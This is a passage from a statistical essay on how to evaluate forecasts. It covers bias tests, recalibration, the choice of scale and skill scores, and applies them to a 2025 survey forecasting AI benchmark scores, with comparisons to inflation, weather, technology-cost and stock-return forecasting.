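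This became what Webb, in *The Irrelevance of Tests for Bias in Series of Macroeconomic Forecasts*, called "the standard test for bias". The name is misleading, because unbiased forecasts can fail the test. Holden and Peel (1990), in *On Testing for Unbiasedness and Efficiency of Forecasts*, showed that a = 0 and b = 1 is sufficient for unbiasedness but not necessary. The average error is 0 whenever a = (1 − b) × the average forecast. The wide forecaster has a = 30, b = 0.5 and an average forecast of 60, so the bias is 0 because (1 − 0.5) × 60 = 30. To test for bias alone, it is enough to check whether the average error differs from 0.

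The Bank of Korea's inflation forecasts are a real case where the two tests disagree. Seong and Lee (2025), in *Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?*, applied both to 26 forecasts made four quarters ahead. Inflation was on average only 0.13 percentage points higher than forecast, which could easily be chance (p = 0.76). Yet the fitted line was

inflation = 1.56 + 0.42 × forecast,

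and the joint test rejected a = 0 and b = 1 with a p-value that rounds to 0.00. When the bank forecast 2%, the line gives 2.4%, and when it forecast 3%, the line gives 2.8%. The errors cancel on average because forecasts below about 2.7% tended to be too low and forecasts above it too high.

The bank's inflation target may be part of the explanation. According to Seong and Lee, longer-range forecasts converge on the target, which fell from 3% to 2% in 2016. Inflation was below target during 2013–2016 and above it in 2021–2022. Forecasts near 3% would therefore often have been followed by low inflation, and forecasts near 2% by high inflation.

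### Which errors a correction can remove

A reader who knows a and b can replace each forecast f with a + b × f. This is called recalibration. How much it helps depends on what kind of errors the forecaster makes. Mincer and Zarnowitz divide the mean squared error, the average of the squared errors, into three parts:

mean squared error = bias² + (1 − b)² × var(f) + (1 − R²) × var(y).

The first part comes from forecasts that are too high or too low on average, and the second from a slope that isn't 1. Recalibration removes both. The third part is the variance in outcomes that the regression line doesn't explain, and shifting or rescaling the forecasts can't reduce it.

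Among the invented forecasters from the first section, the low forecaster has a mean squared error of 400, all of it from bias. The wide and flat forecasters both have a mean squared error of 62.5. For the wide forecaster, 50 of this comes from the slope and 12.5 is unexplained, so recalibration would remove 80% of the error. The flat forecaster's error is all unexplained, so recalibration would not reduce it.

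Real forecasts vary just as much. In one set of forecasts of US consumer spending, bias made up 76% of the mean squared error, the slope 12% and unexplained variance the remaining 12%. For the same group's forecasts of industrial production, the shares were 2%, 3% and 95%. A linear correction would have removed most of the squared error in the first set and almost none in the second.

These percentages are the most that a correction could have achieved, because Mincer and Zarnowitz calculated a and b from the outcomes themselves, which a forecaster in 1953 didn't know. A correction made in advance also works only if the forecaster's habits and the economy's behavior stay much the same. Seong and Lee tried several corrections that used only the Bank of Korea's past forecasts and errors. These generally made the forecasts more accurate, and the most consistent one relied on the tendency of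 one period's error to carry over into the next. Few AI forecasters have a record long enough to test such corrections.

### Measuring only the order

Sometimes an evaluator only wants to know whether forecasters put targets in the right order. Rank correlation replaces each forecast and outcome with its rank and calculates the correlation between the two sets of ranks. Pairwise accuracy, a simpler measure, is the share of all pairs of targets in which the target with the higher forecast also had the higher outcome. Guessing gets half the pairs right on average.

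Neither measure changes if someone stretches or shifts all the forecasts. One very high or low score also can't dominate the result, as it can in a regression. But ranks discard the size of the gaps, so a forecaster who puts two benchmarks 40 points apart gets the same credit as one who puts them 1 point apart.

*Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (Park, Mendes and colleagues, 2025) used both average error and pairwise accuracy. The researchers gave language models written descriptions of benchmarks, with the names and results removed, and asked them to predict the scores that GPT-4 and GPT-4o had received in published papers. On 1,523 results from 2025, GPT-5 missed by 14.8 points on average and Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, by 19.6. When the researchers compared parts of the same benchmark tested under the same conditions, GPT-5's pairwise accuracy was nearly 20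 percentage points higher than Qwen3-32B's.

A gap of about 5 points in average error went with a large difference in how well the models ordered pairs. The 5-point gap is meaningful, because always guessing the average score would have missed by 23.0 points, and GPT-5 improved on that by 8.2 points while Qwen3-32B improved by only 3.4. The two measures also cover different comparisons, since average error includes differences between unrelated benchmarks and pairwise accuracy doesn't. The results are a good reason to report both measures, though they don't show that average error hid the difference between the models.

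Park and colleagues also asked seven PhD students to predict 20 scores each. The students' average error was 19.6 points, not much better than the 21.7 from always guessing the average score. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.40 with the actual scores, so they knew something about which benchmarks would be hard. The researchers treat this result as exploratory because so few people took part.

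### Four benchmarks from the 2025 survey

Four of the benchmarks in the AI Digest survey are scored in percentages, so they can go into one regression without conversion. The forecasts are the survey medians, and the outcomes are the ones Epoch AI published. The average forecast is 62.5% and the average outcome is 69.05%.

| Benchmark | Forecast | Outcome | Forecast minus average | Outcome minus average | Product |
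|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88 | 80.9 | 25.5 | 11.85 | 302.2 |
| Cybench | 62 | 82 | −0.5 | 12.95 | −6.5 |
| OSWorld | 60 | 72.6 | −2.5 | 3.55 | −8.9 |
| FrontierMath | 40 | 40.7 | −22.5 | −28.35 | 637.9 |

The products add up to 924.7. The squares of the numbers in the fourth column add up to 1,163, and those in the fifth to 1,124.45. From these totals:

- slope = 924.7 / 1,163 = 0.80
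- intercept = 69.05 − 0.795 × 62.5 = 19.4
- correlation = 924.7 / √(1,163 × 1,124.45) = 0.81
- R-squared = 0.81² = 0.65

At face value, this is a good result. The forecasts were only slightly too spread out, and they account for about two thirds of the variance in outcomes. They were also 6.55 points too low on average. The mean squared error is 152.4, of which bias contributes 42.9 (28%), the slope 12.2 (8%) and unexplained variance 97.3 (64%). Correcting the bias and slope with full hindsight would have removed only about a third of the mean squared error.

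Four points are very few for fitting a line, however. The squared residuals add up to 389.2. Dividing by 2 (the number of points minus the two fitted coefficients) gives 194.6, and the standard error of the slope is √(194.6 / 1,163) = 0.41. With four points, a 95% confidence interval extends 4.30 standard errors either side of the estimate, compared with about 1.96 in a large sample. The interval is therefore 0.80 ± 1.76, or about −0.96 to 2.56.

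That interval includes both 0 and 1, so the data are compatible with forecasts that contained no linear information and with forecasts that had exactly the right spread. It also includes negative slopes and slopes above 2, which would mean the forecasts should have been more than twice as far apart. The interval assumes four independent outcomes with well-behaved errors, which is doubtful here. The section on testing with few and related outcomes describes better intervals.

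The survey easily passes the joint test, but passing means little here. S₀ is 609.7 and S₁ is 389.2, so F is 0.57 and the p-value is about 0.64. A test of whether the slope is 0 gives a p-value of about 0.19, so at the usual 5% level we also can't reject the hypothesis that the forecasts were useless. With so few points, an evaluator who reports only the joint test could describe almost any forecaster as unbiased and efficient.

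Most of the result comes from FrontierMath, which contributes 637.9 of the 924.7 in the last column. Without it, the slope falls to 0.15 and R-squared to 0.21. The starting scores already differed widely. Even after o3, the best FrontierMath score was 24%, compared with at least 55% on SWE-bench Verified. These differences are one reason raw scores make forecasters look better than they should, as the next section explains. The late correction to OSWorld matters much less. With the original outcome of 66.3%, the slope would have been 0.81 and R-squared 0.69.

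Respondents put five of the six pairs of benchmarks in the right order. The exception was SWE-bench Verified and Cybench. Respondents expected SWE-bench Verified to finish 26 points ahead, but it finished 1.1 points behind. A random ordering would do at least this well one time in six, because four of the 24 possible orderings of four benchmarks get at least five pairs right.

### Forecasters who don't report the average

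All of this assumes that forecasters try to report the conditional expectation, but they may have good reasons to report something else. The AI Digest survey, for example, asked for medians. Suppose a company's revenue is equally likely to end up at 0.8, 1 or 1.8 times some figure. The median is that figure, but the average is 1.2 times as large. A forecaster who reported the correct median for many such companies would still have a slope of 1.2 in an ordinary regression and would look too cautious.

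If the forecasts are medians, they can be tested with median regression instead. It chooses the line that minimises the sum of the absolute distances to the points, rather than the squared distances, and correct medians should then give a = 0 and b = 1. Fosten and colleagues extend the test to any quantile (the value below which a given share of outcomes fall) and note that the fitted coefficients can also be used to recalibrate the forecasts. They tested a standard model's forecasts of how bad the worst days on the US stock market would be. The model underestimated the risk in calm periods and overestimated it in turbulent ones, which corresponds to a slope below 1.

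On the four survey benchmarks, median regression gives a slope of 0.30 instead of 0.80. The absolute distances from the new line total 34.8 points, compared with 40.4 for the unadjusted forecasts, so the line is only slightly better. It also passes exactly through SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld, so it depends heavily on those two benchmarks. The lower slope therefore shouldn't be taken as evidence that the respondents exaggerated, but it does show that a reasonable change of method can change the slope this much.

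Strategic forecasts are harder to interpret, because they can produce a slope other than 1, or a large bias, even when the forecasters understood the evidence well. Seong and Lee cite research by Capistrán which suggests that the US Federal Reserve considers it worse to underestimate inflation than to overestimate it. They also cite a study by Scotese of whether Fed staff smooth their forecasts to protect their reputation. An AI company that publishes a revenue forecast may similarly have investors in mind.

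A slope other than 1 doesn't prove that a forecaster is irrational, but readers can still use it to correct the forecasts. If a company's forecasts have reliably had a slope of 0.5, readers should halve the differences between them, whether the cause is noise, overconfidence or salesmanship. This correction stops working if the motive changes, for example if the company learns that investors are discounting its forecasts and inflates them further. R-squared is less affected by motives than the slope is, since raising every forecast by 20% leaves it unchanged.

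## Choosing a scale for the targets

On the four percentage benchmarks, the forecast regression gave an R-squared of 0.65. Much of that comes from differences between the benchmarks that everybody could see before making a forecast. At the end of 2024, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 55% and the best on FrontierMath was 2%, so anyone could guess which would be higher a year later. An evaluator can try to remove such differences by putting the targets on another scale, but there are several reasonable scales, and the correlation between forecasts and outcomes on these four benchmarks ranges from −0.19 to 0.92 depending on the choice.

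### Differences that everyone could see

The starting scores alone predict the outcomes better than the survey respondents did, with a correlation of 0.89 compared with 0.81 for the forecasts. The forecasts correlate at 0.98 with the starting scores, which therefore account for 96% of the variance in the forecasts. With only four benchmarks, the other 4% is far too little to show whether respondents knew anything beyond the starting scores. They may have understood AI progress well, or they may have added about 33 points to each starting score on the survey form.

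Weather forecasters have the same problem. In *Measuring forecast skill*, Hamill and Juras (2006) explain that Hamill had once found that a standard score rated five-day wind forecasts as far more skilful than experience suggested. To show how this can happen, they imagine a planet with two small islands where forecasting the weather is impossible. Daily maximum temperatures vary randomly around an average of α on one island and −α on the other, with a standard deviation of 1 on both. Each island's forecasts are random draws from its own temperature distribution, so they contain no information about any particular day.

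Hamill and Juras simulated 40,000 days for each value of α and scored forecasts of whether the temperature would be above zero. When they pooled the two islands, three standard scores all showed skill. The apparent skill grew as the islands' averages moved apart, until the forecasts looked almost perfect.

A correlation behaves the same way. Across both islands, the covariance of forecast and outcome is α² and the variance of each is α² + 1, so the correlation is α² / (α² + 1). This is 0.5 when α is 1 and 0.8 when α is 2, although the correlation on each island is 0. The benchmarks in the AI Digest survey correspond to the islands in this example.

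Hamill and Juras recommend scoring each climate separately. A regression can do something similar if the evaluator subtracts its group's average forecast from each forecast and its group's average outcome from each outcome. This would suit a survey with a dozen coding benchmarks and a dozen mathematics benchmarks. The method ignores any skill at predicting how the groups will differ, and it can't work if each group has only one target, because every number becomes 0.

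Meteorologists also have a measure called the anomaly correlation, which uses departures from climatology, the long-run average for a place and time of year. If f is the forecast, y the outcome and c the climatology, one common version is

anomaly correlation = Σ(f − c)(y − c) / √[Σ(f − c)² × Σ(y − c)²].

A forecaster gets no credit here for saying that July will be warmer than January. c is also available before the forecast, unlike a group mean calculated from the outcomes. Benchmarks have no equivalent of c, since the best score never falls and has no stable average to return to. The nearest substitute is the starting score. The Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research lists both climatology and persistence (no change from the latest observation) among the unskilled forecasts that real ones should beat.

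### Changes in points

Finance researchers make a similar adjustment when they study returns instead of prices. If one share costs $500 and another costs $5, forecasts of no change will correlate almost perfectly with next month's prices, but they won't help anyone decide which share to buy. A return is the change in price divided by the starting price, so using returns removes the known difference in price level between the two shares.

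For a benchmark with starting score s, the simplest version is the change in points, y − s for the outcome and f − s for the forecast:

| Benchmark | Forecast change | Actual change | Forecast change minus average | Actual change minus average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 33.0 | 25.9 | −0.375 | −14.025 | 5.3 |
| Cybench | 27.0 | 47.0 | −6.375 | 7.075 | −45.1 |
| OSWorld | 35.5 | 48.1 | 2.125 | 8.175 | 17.4 |
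| FrontierMath | 38.0 | 38.7 | 4.625 | −1.225 | −5.7 |

The products add up to −28.1. The squares of the numbers in the fourth column add up to 66.7, and those in the fifth to 315.1. The correlation is therefore −28.1 / √(66.7 × 315.1) = −0.19, and the slope is −28.1 / 66.7 = −0.42.

The good result has disappeared. Respondents expected similar gains on all four benchmarks, between 27 and 38 points, and the small differences between their forecasts didn't predict the differences between the actual gains. They expected Cybench to gain least, but it gained 47 points, almost as much as OSWorld. With only four benchmarks, a correlation of −0.19 is too close to 0 to show that the forecasts were misleading, but it isn't evidence that they were informative either.

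Measuring changes instead of scores leaves the errors the same. A forecast of 88% for an outcome of 80.9% is still 7.1 points too high after 55 is subtracted from both numbers. But the forecasts have less variation to explain. The squared distances of the outcomes from their average add up to 1,124 for scores but only 315 for changes, because most of the variation in final scores was already present in the starting scores.

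### Allowing for the ceiling

Changes in points ignore how much room a benchmark has left. SWE-bench Verified could gain at most 45 points, while FrontierMath could gain 98. One answer is to measure the share of the remaining headroom that was closed,

(y − s) / (100 − s).

A system that halves its failure rate closes half the headroom, whether its score rises from 20% to 60% or from 90% to 95%. The forecast and actual shares of headroom closed were 73% and 58% for SWE-bench Verified, 42% and 72% for Cybench, 47% and 64% for OSWorld, and 39% and 39% for FrontierMath. The correlation between forecasts and outcomes is 0.09.

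Headroom also makes it possible to include RE-Bench, which isn't a percentage. The estimated maximum scores that Epoch AI lists for its seven tasks average 1.82, so the forecast was for 41% of the headroom and the outcome was 43%. With all five benchmarks the correlation is 0.21. (This treats the outcome as if it covered all seven tasks.)

This scale's weakness is that the evaluator has to know the highest achievable score. SWE-bench Verified has faulty problems, and respondents who expected its scores to level off put the limit at about 90%. Lowering the ceiling from 100% to 90% for that benchmark alone raises the correlation across the four benchmarks from 0.09 to 0.55.

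Log-odds are another way to handle both ends of a percentage scale. If p is the score as a fraction, its log-odds are

ln[p / (1 − p)].

A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 90% has 2.2 and 99% has 4.6, so going from 90% to 99% counts for as much as going from 50% to 92%. The case for using log-odds is that benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again near the top. If that curve is logistic, as is usually assumed, it becomes a straight line in log-odds.

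| Benchmark | Starting log-odds | Forecast change | Actual change | Product of distances from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.20 | 1.79 | 1.24 | 0.19 |
| Cybench | −0.62 | 1.11 | 2.14 | 0.10 |
| OSWorld | −1.13 | 1.53 | 2.10 | 0.07 |
| FrontierMath | −3.89 | 3.49 | 3.52 | 1.91 |

The average forecast change is 1.98 and the average actual change is 2.25. The products of the paired deviations from these averages add up to 2.26, and the squared deviations add up to 3.27 for the forecast changes and 2.65 for the actual changes. The correlation is 2.26 / √(3.27 × 2.65) = 0.77.

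Almost all of this comes from FrontierMath. Without it, the correlation is −0.81. When the best FrontierMath score rose from 2% to 40.7%, the odds of solving a problem became 34 times higher, compared with 3.5 times for SWE-bench Verified. Any forecast well above 10% on FrontierMath therefore implied a huge gain in log-odds. The result also depends on very small differences in the starting score. If FrontierMath had started at 1% instead of 2%, with the same forecasts and outcomes, the correlation would have been 0.87.

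If the flat forecaster from the first section predicted 60% for all four benchmarks, the forecasts would give no information about which would score highest. But the predicted changes in log-odds would have a correlation of 0.98 with the actual changes. Subtracting the starting scores removes one known difference between the benchmarks but introduces another, because predicting the same final score for all of them implies that FrontierMath, which started lowest, will gain most.

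### Changing the starting scores

The highest correlation, 0.92, comes from using the starting scores after OpenAI announced o3, which were 71.7% for SWE-bench Verified and 24% for FrontierMath. The other two starting scores stay the same. In the order of the tables above, the forecast changes are 16.3, 27, 35.5 and 16 points, and the actual changes are 9.2, 47, 48.1 and 16.7 points.

The forecasts and outcomes are the same as before, but the evaluator has subtracted another 16.7 points from both numbers for SWE-bench Verified and another 22 from both numbers for FrontierMath. On a chart, this moves two of the four points down and to the left, which creates a rising line.

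Suppose a forecaster had predicted the same gain on every benchmark from the original starting scores. These forecasts contain no information about which benchmarks will improve most. But they have a correlation of 0.94 with the outcomes when measured from the starting scores after o3, which is higher than the survey's correlation.

The newer starting scores are correct, and they suit the people who answered after the announcement, but the survey medians also include earlier answers. The newer scores also include o3's progress on only two of the four benchmarks, so those two had less left to gain regardless of what people forecast.

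The table below puts the five scales together. The last column is for the flat forecaster who predicts 60% for everything.

| Scale | Correlation | Slope | Pairs in the right order | Correlation for the flat forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 0.81 | 0.80 | 5 of 6 | none |
| Changes in points | −0.19 | −0.42 | 3 of 6 | 0.48 |
| Share of headroom closed | 0.09 | 0.08 | 3 of 6 | −0.38 |
| Changes in log-odds | 0.77 | 0.69 | 3 of 6 | 0.98 |
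| Changes in points after o3 | 0.92 | 1.99 | 5 of 6 | 0.59 |

On log-odds, respondents put only half the pairs in the right order, no better than guessing. That is another sign that one extreme benchmark produced the correlation of 0.77. The last column is a simple check on any scale. If a forecaster who treats all the targets alike does well, high scores on that scale reflect something other than knowledge of how the targets would differ.

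### Logarithms for revenue and time horizons

Revenue and time horizons have no ceiling and tend to grow multiplicatively, so the natural scale for them is the logarithm of the ratio of the value y to the starting value s, log(y / s). In base 2, one unit is a doubling.

In the survey's revenue question, the forecast rise from $4.7 billion to $16 billion was 1.77 doublings, and the actual rise to $30.4 billion was 2.69. Starting from the corrected figure of $6.4 billion, the rises are 1.32 and 2.25 doublings. The forecast was too low by 0.93 doublings in both cases, because the starting value cancels out.

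The case for logarithms is even stronger for time horizons. A rise from 8 to 16 hours counts as much as all the progress from 0 to 8 hours on a linear scale, but on a logarithmic scale it is one doubling, the same as a rise from 1 to 2 minutes.

Using a log scale can change which forecasts look worst. On the public opinion question, the median forecast missed by 1.4 points, a smaller miss than on three of the four percentage benchmarks, all but FrontierMath. But a log scale measures misses as ratios, and by that measure the public opinion forecast was worse than the revenue forecast. It was 3.2 times the outcome, while the revenue outcome was 1.9 times the forecast.

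Logarithms can't make revenue comparable with benchmark scores, because there is no reason one doubling of revenue should equal one unit of log-odds on Cybench. To put both on the same chart, the evaluator needs to know roughly how large a change is normal for each.

### Dividing by volatility

An evaluator can put the targets on a common scale by dividing each target's forecast change and actual change by K, the standard deviation of that target's past changes from one period to the next. A scaled change of 1 is then a typical movement for that target.

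Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used this method to pool forecasts of the costs of very different technologies. They began with 66, from transistors and DNA sequencing to milk and beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. For each technology, they pretended to be at some date in the past, averaged the previous five yearly changes in the logarithm of cost, and assumed that this average change would continue. Repeating this for every possible date, and for every horizon up to 20 years, gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with what happened.

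The volatility K was 0.83 for DNA sequencing and 0.02 for milk, so a typical one-year deviation from trend was a factor of about 2.3 for DNA sequencing and about 2% for milk. Without normalisation, squared errors for DNA sequencing would typically be more than a thousand times as large as those for milk, and a pooled average would mostly describe the most volatile technologies. These also tended to improve fastest, and a linear fit of volatility to rate of improvement had an R-squared of 0.87.

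Farmer and Lafond's model treats the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that each year's cost is last year's plus a constant trend and a random shock. If m is the number of past changes used and τ the number of years ahead, the expected squared error, after dividing the error by the estimated K, is

[(m − 1) / (m − 3)] × (τ + τ² / m).

The formula includes τ because shocks accumulate, and τ² / m because the forecaster has to estimate the trend from m changes and will get it slightly wrong. The fraction in front corrects for having to estimate K as well. With m = 5, the formula gives 2.4 for one year ahead, 20 for five years and 60 for ten. Dividing each error by both K and the square root of τ + τ² / m puts short and long forecasts on the same scale.

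According to Farmer and Lafond, normalised errors for different technologies and horizons follow approximately the same distribution, once the model allows for one year's shock partly carrying over into the next. Past forecast errors for chemicals and computer memory can therefore help show how reliable a solar power forecast is. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) uses normalised errors to compare Moore's law, in which costs fall steadily over time, with Wright's law, in which they fall with cumulative production. Forecasts from the two rules usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts.

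There are two reasons for caution. Farmer and Lafond chose the 53 technologies using each one's whole history, so they left out cases such as nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster in the past wouldn't have known which technologies to leave out. Farmer and Lafond also point out that many of their units aren't constant, since a television today is much better than an early one. They expect better units would make the forecasts more accurate.

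The method is hard to use on AI benchmarks because most are too new to have a history. SWE-bench Verified and Cybench came out in August 2024 and OSWorld in April 2024, so all three were less than eight months old when the AI Digest survey opened. Even five yearly changes give only a rough estimate of K. An evaluator could borrow a typical volatility from older benchmarks, but dividing several benchmarks by the same number wouldn't change their correlation.

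### A common capability scale

A different approach is to convert every benchmark score into an estimate of the ability needed to reach it. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this with a method described by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Their model is

score = σ(α × (C − D)),

where C is the capability of the AI system, D is the difficulty of the benchmark and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A system whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The steepness α depends on how varied the tasks are. If α is 1, a system one unit above the difficulty scores 73%. If α is 2, it scores 88%.

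Ho and colleagues fitted this model to 1,324 scores of 179 AI systems on 38 benchmarks. No system had taken all the tests, but the benchmarks had enough systems in common to be linked. The zero and the size of the unit are arbitrary, so they set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its steepness to 1. On this scale, the best systems improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

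The model also shows what log-odds leave out. Rearranging the formula gives

change in C = change in log-odds / α.

Changes in log-odds therefore measure changes in capability, but they are comparable across benchmarks only if the benchmarks have the same α. A benchmark whose tasks are about equally hard has a high α, so its score can rise steeply after a small improvement in AI systems. Dividing the changes in log-odds by α corrects for this.

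For a fair test, the evaluator has to estimate α and D from scores that were available when people made their forecasts. Otherwise the outcomes help determine the scale. This is difficult for new benchmarks because when almost every system scores near zero, as on FrontierMath at the end of 2024, the scores provide little evidence of how steep the curve will be. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason.

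A single number also can't describe every system well. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the model predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. A forecaster might correctly expect AI companies to concentrate on coding, but on a scale that assumes one general ability, the extra progress in coding would count only as error.

Surveys can avoid the conversion by asking forecasters to predict the index directly, as the 2026 survey does. But each forecasting round then has one target instead of many, so we can't calculate a correlation across targets.

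### Do benchmark scores have a natural unit?

Critics of benchmark trends object that, on most of these scales, the number of points an improvement earns depends on which tasks the benchmark's designers chose. If many of the problems are about equally difficult, a small improvement can raise the score by 20 points, and a larger one may later raise it by only 5. On this view, a higher score is evidence that one system is better than another, but the size of the gap has no fixed meaning. Slopes and correlations depend on the sizes of gaps, so they would partly reflect the designers' choices.

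Putting everything on a capability scale doesn't fully answer this, because the size of the gaps depends on the assumed curve. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the scores about as well as the S-shaped curve (R-squared of 0.868 against 0.864). Evaluators should start from changes in log-odds if the S-shaped curve is right, or changes in points if the straight line is. The data on 179 systems don't show which is better, but for the four survey benchmarks, one choice gives 0.77 and the other −0.19 (before any correction for steepness).

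Ordinary scores are a good target for one benchmark at a time, because the survey asked for scores. A forecast that Cybench would reach 62% was 20 points too low, whatever a point on Cybench means. This reasoning fails for a regression across benchmarks, which treats 20 points on Cybench as equal to 20 points on FrontierMath.

Another option is to use only the order of the results. This works for an evaluator who has many forecasting rounds on the same benchmark. Between benchmarks, however, the order also depends on the scale. For example, respondents ordered five of the six pairs of benchmarks correctly by final score, but only three by change in points.

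A third option is to use targets whose units mean something outside the test, such as dollars or hours of human work. These are easier to interpret, but the evaluator still has to choose between the quantity and its logarithm. Ho and colleagues found that their capability estimates predicted the logarithm of METR's time horizon well, with an R-squared of 0.85. They also found that a steady gain of 0.55 units a year on their scale corresponds to a time horizon that grows 7.6-fold a year, so progress that is linear in their estimates is exponential in the time horizon.

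That R-squared is also the best evidence that the capability scale measures more than the habits of benchmark designers. Among the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data, the median R-squared for predicting time horizons was 0.62. The estimated rate of progress also stayed close to 0.55 when Ho and colleagues repeatedly dropped some benchmarks at random. Still, the capability scale and time horizons both rely heavily on software and reasoning tasks, so their agreement doesn't give either a natural unit.

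No calculation can find the one correct scale, as the objection says, but that doesn't make every result arbitrary. If forecasts did well on changes measured in points, headroom and log-odds, the choice of tasks would be an unlikely explanation for their success. The AI Digest forecasts didn't do well on all three scales.

### Fix one scale beforehand and report the others

The evaluator should choose the main scale before seeing the outcomes and record the starting scores and ceilings it uses. For percentage benchmarks, changes in percentage points are a sensible default because they need no assumed ceiling or curve. If several targets start close to 0% or 100%, log-odds may be better, as long as the evaluator also reports the result without the most extreme target. The evaluator should use logarithms for revenue and time horizons. Dividing by volatility makes sense for targets with a long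 history, and a capability index makes sense for benchmarks with scores for many of the same systems.

Choosing the scale after the outcomes are known makes it too easy to find a good result. With four independent targets and one scale, forecasts unrelated to the outcomes will reach a correlation of at least 0.92, positive or negative, about 8% of the time. An evaluator who tries five scales and publishes the best result is more likely to find such a correlation by chance, and readers who see only that result can't tell that other scales were tried.

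The evaluator should also publish the results on the other scales, since readers may have good reasons to prefer one of them. In the 2025 survey, the main result is that the scales disagree. Respondents predicted the final scores fairly well, but the results on these four benchmarks don't show that respondents knew which benchmarks would improve most. An evaluator can still choose the scale for the 2026 survey before the final results arrive.

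## Comparing forecasts with simple rules and with one another

Respondents to the 2025 survey expected scores on the four percentage benchmarks to rise by 33.4 points on average. Adding 33.4 points to every starting score, which requires no knowledge of coding or mathematics, would have produced a smaller squared error than the median forecasts did. Evaluators compare forecasts with mechanical rules like this one to find out how much of a forecaster's success required insight.

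### The no-change rule, the trend rule and the skill score

The no-change rule forecasts that a target will stay at its starting score s. The trend rule forecasts that it will keep moving at its past rate. If the target stood at p when it was measured m years before the forecast, the trend forecast for τ years ahead is

s + τ × (s − p) / m.

For revenue and time horizons the evaluator uses the logarithms of s and p, so that the rule continues a growth rate. The skill score compares forecasts with either rule:

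skill = 1 − (sum of the forecasts' squared errors / sum of the rule's squared errors).

Perfect forecasts score 1, forecasts that do as well as the rule score 0, and forecasts that do worse score below 0. The table gives the errors (outcome minus forecast) on the four benchmarks, using the original starting scores.

| Benchmark | Median forecast | No change | Equal gains of 33.4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
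| SWE-bench Verified | −7.1 | 25.9 | −7.5 |
| Cybench | 20.0 | 47.0 | 13.6 |
| OSWorld | 12.6 | 48.1 | 14.7 |
| FrontierMath | 0.7 | 38.7 | 5.3 |
| Sum of squares | 610 | 6,691 | 487 |

Against the no-change rule, the forecasts have a skill of 1 − 610/6,691 = 0.91. This is weak evidence of forecasting ability, because the best score on a fixed benchmark can't fall, and anyone who expected a reasonable amount of progress would have beaten this rule. Against equal gains, the skill is 1 − 610/487 = −0.25, so the distinctions the respondents drew between benchmarks made their forecasts worse. They still deserve credit for the general size of the gains, since the 33.4 points came from their own forecasts.

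These benchmarks were too new for a proper trend rule. How much of the past a trend rule uses can also decide the result. Cotra writes on Planned Obsolescence that she had heard AI revenue was growing three- to fourfold a year. Tripling the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion gives $14.1 billion, and quadrupling it gives $18.8 billion. When errors are measured in doublings, the median forecast of $16 billion beats the first rule, with a skill of 0.30, but does worse than the second, with a skill of −0.78.

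Cotra's forecasts for the end of 2026 have the same problem. She expects METR's 50% time horizon to reach 24 hours, up from 4 hours 49 minutes. METR's January 2026 figures give a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, but about 196 days since 2019. Continuing the faster trend for a year gives about 83 hours, and continuing the slower one gives about 18, so her forecast is very cautious compared with the first and slightly bold compared with the second. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, she forecast 169, starting from a top score of 154 and recent growth of 15.5 points a year. That is almost exactly what the trend rule predicts, so if her forecast is right, the rule will be too.

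*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, a 2017 survey of AI researchers, cites a long-term study in which political experts did worse than crude statistical extrapolations, but argues that experts might still be able to foresee AI progress because progress in many technologies has been regular enough to use in forecasting. That regularity also helps simple trend extrapolation, so experts may become more accurate without improving relative to it.

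### What happened to predictors of stock returns

Finance researchers have argued for decades about simple rules for predicting the equity premium, which is the return on the stock market minus the interest rate on safe short-term loans. The simple rule here is to predict the historical mean, which is the average premium up to the date of the forecast. This amounts to a trend rule for the value of an investment in shares, because it assumes that past average growth will continue.

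Welch and Goyal (2007), in *A Comprehensive Look at The Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, tested predictors that other researchers had recommended, such as dividends relative to share prices. For each predictor, they fitted a regression to the data up to a given year, used it to forecast the next year, and repeated this for every later year. The out-of-sample R-squared is the skill score of these forecasts against the historical mean. The in-sample R-squared comes from a single regression fitted to all the years at once.

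| Predictor | In-sample R-squared | Out-of-sample R-squared |
|---|---|---|
| Dividends relative to prices | 0.5% | −2.1% |
| Companies' book value relative to market value | 3.2% | −1.7% |
| Net issuing of shares relative to market value | 8.2% | −5.1% |
| Shares as a proportion of new issues | 9.2% | 2.0% |
| All the standard predictors together | 13.8% | −139.0% |

(Welch and Goyal adjust these figures slightly for sample size.) The regression in the last row, which used every predictor, had one of the best fits to the past but produced very poor forecasts, because it estimated so many coefficients that it fitted chance patterns in the data. The share of new issues is the only predictor in the table with a statistically significant out-of-sample result, which was due to the oil shock of 1973–1975. Another measure, based on consumption, wealth and income, had an out-of-sample R-squared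 of 16.8% when constructed with data from the whole period, but −4.3% when Welch and Goyal used only what investors could have known at the time.

Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, replied that no sensible investor would have followed these regressions blindly. In the early 1930s, shares were cheap relative to earnings, which in theory should lead to high returns. But a regression on the few decades of data then available gave the coefficient the wrong sign and forecast that shares would do worse than safe loans. Campbell and Thompson set the coefficient to 0 whenever its sign was wrong and the forecast to 0 whenever it was negative. With both restrictions, seven of their predictors reached an out-of-sample R-squared of at least 2% in annual data. They describe the correct sign as the one theory expects "estimated over the full sample", so their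 test may still have involved a little hindsight.

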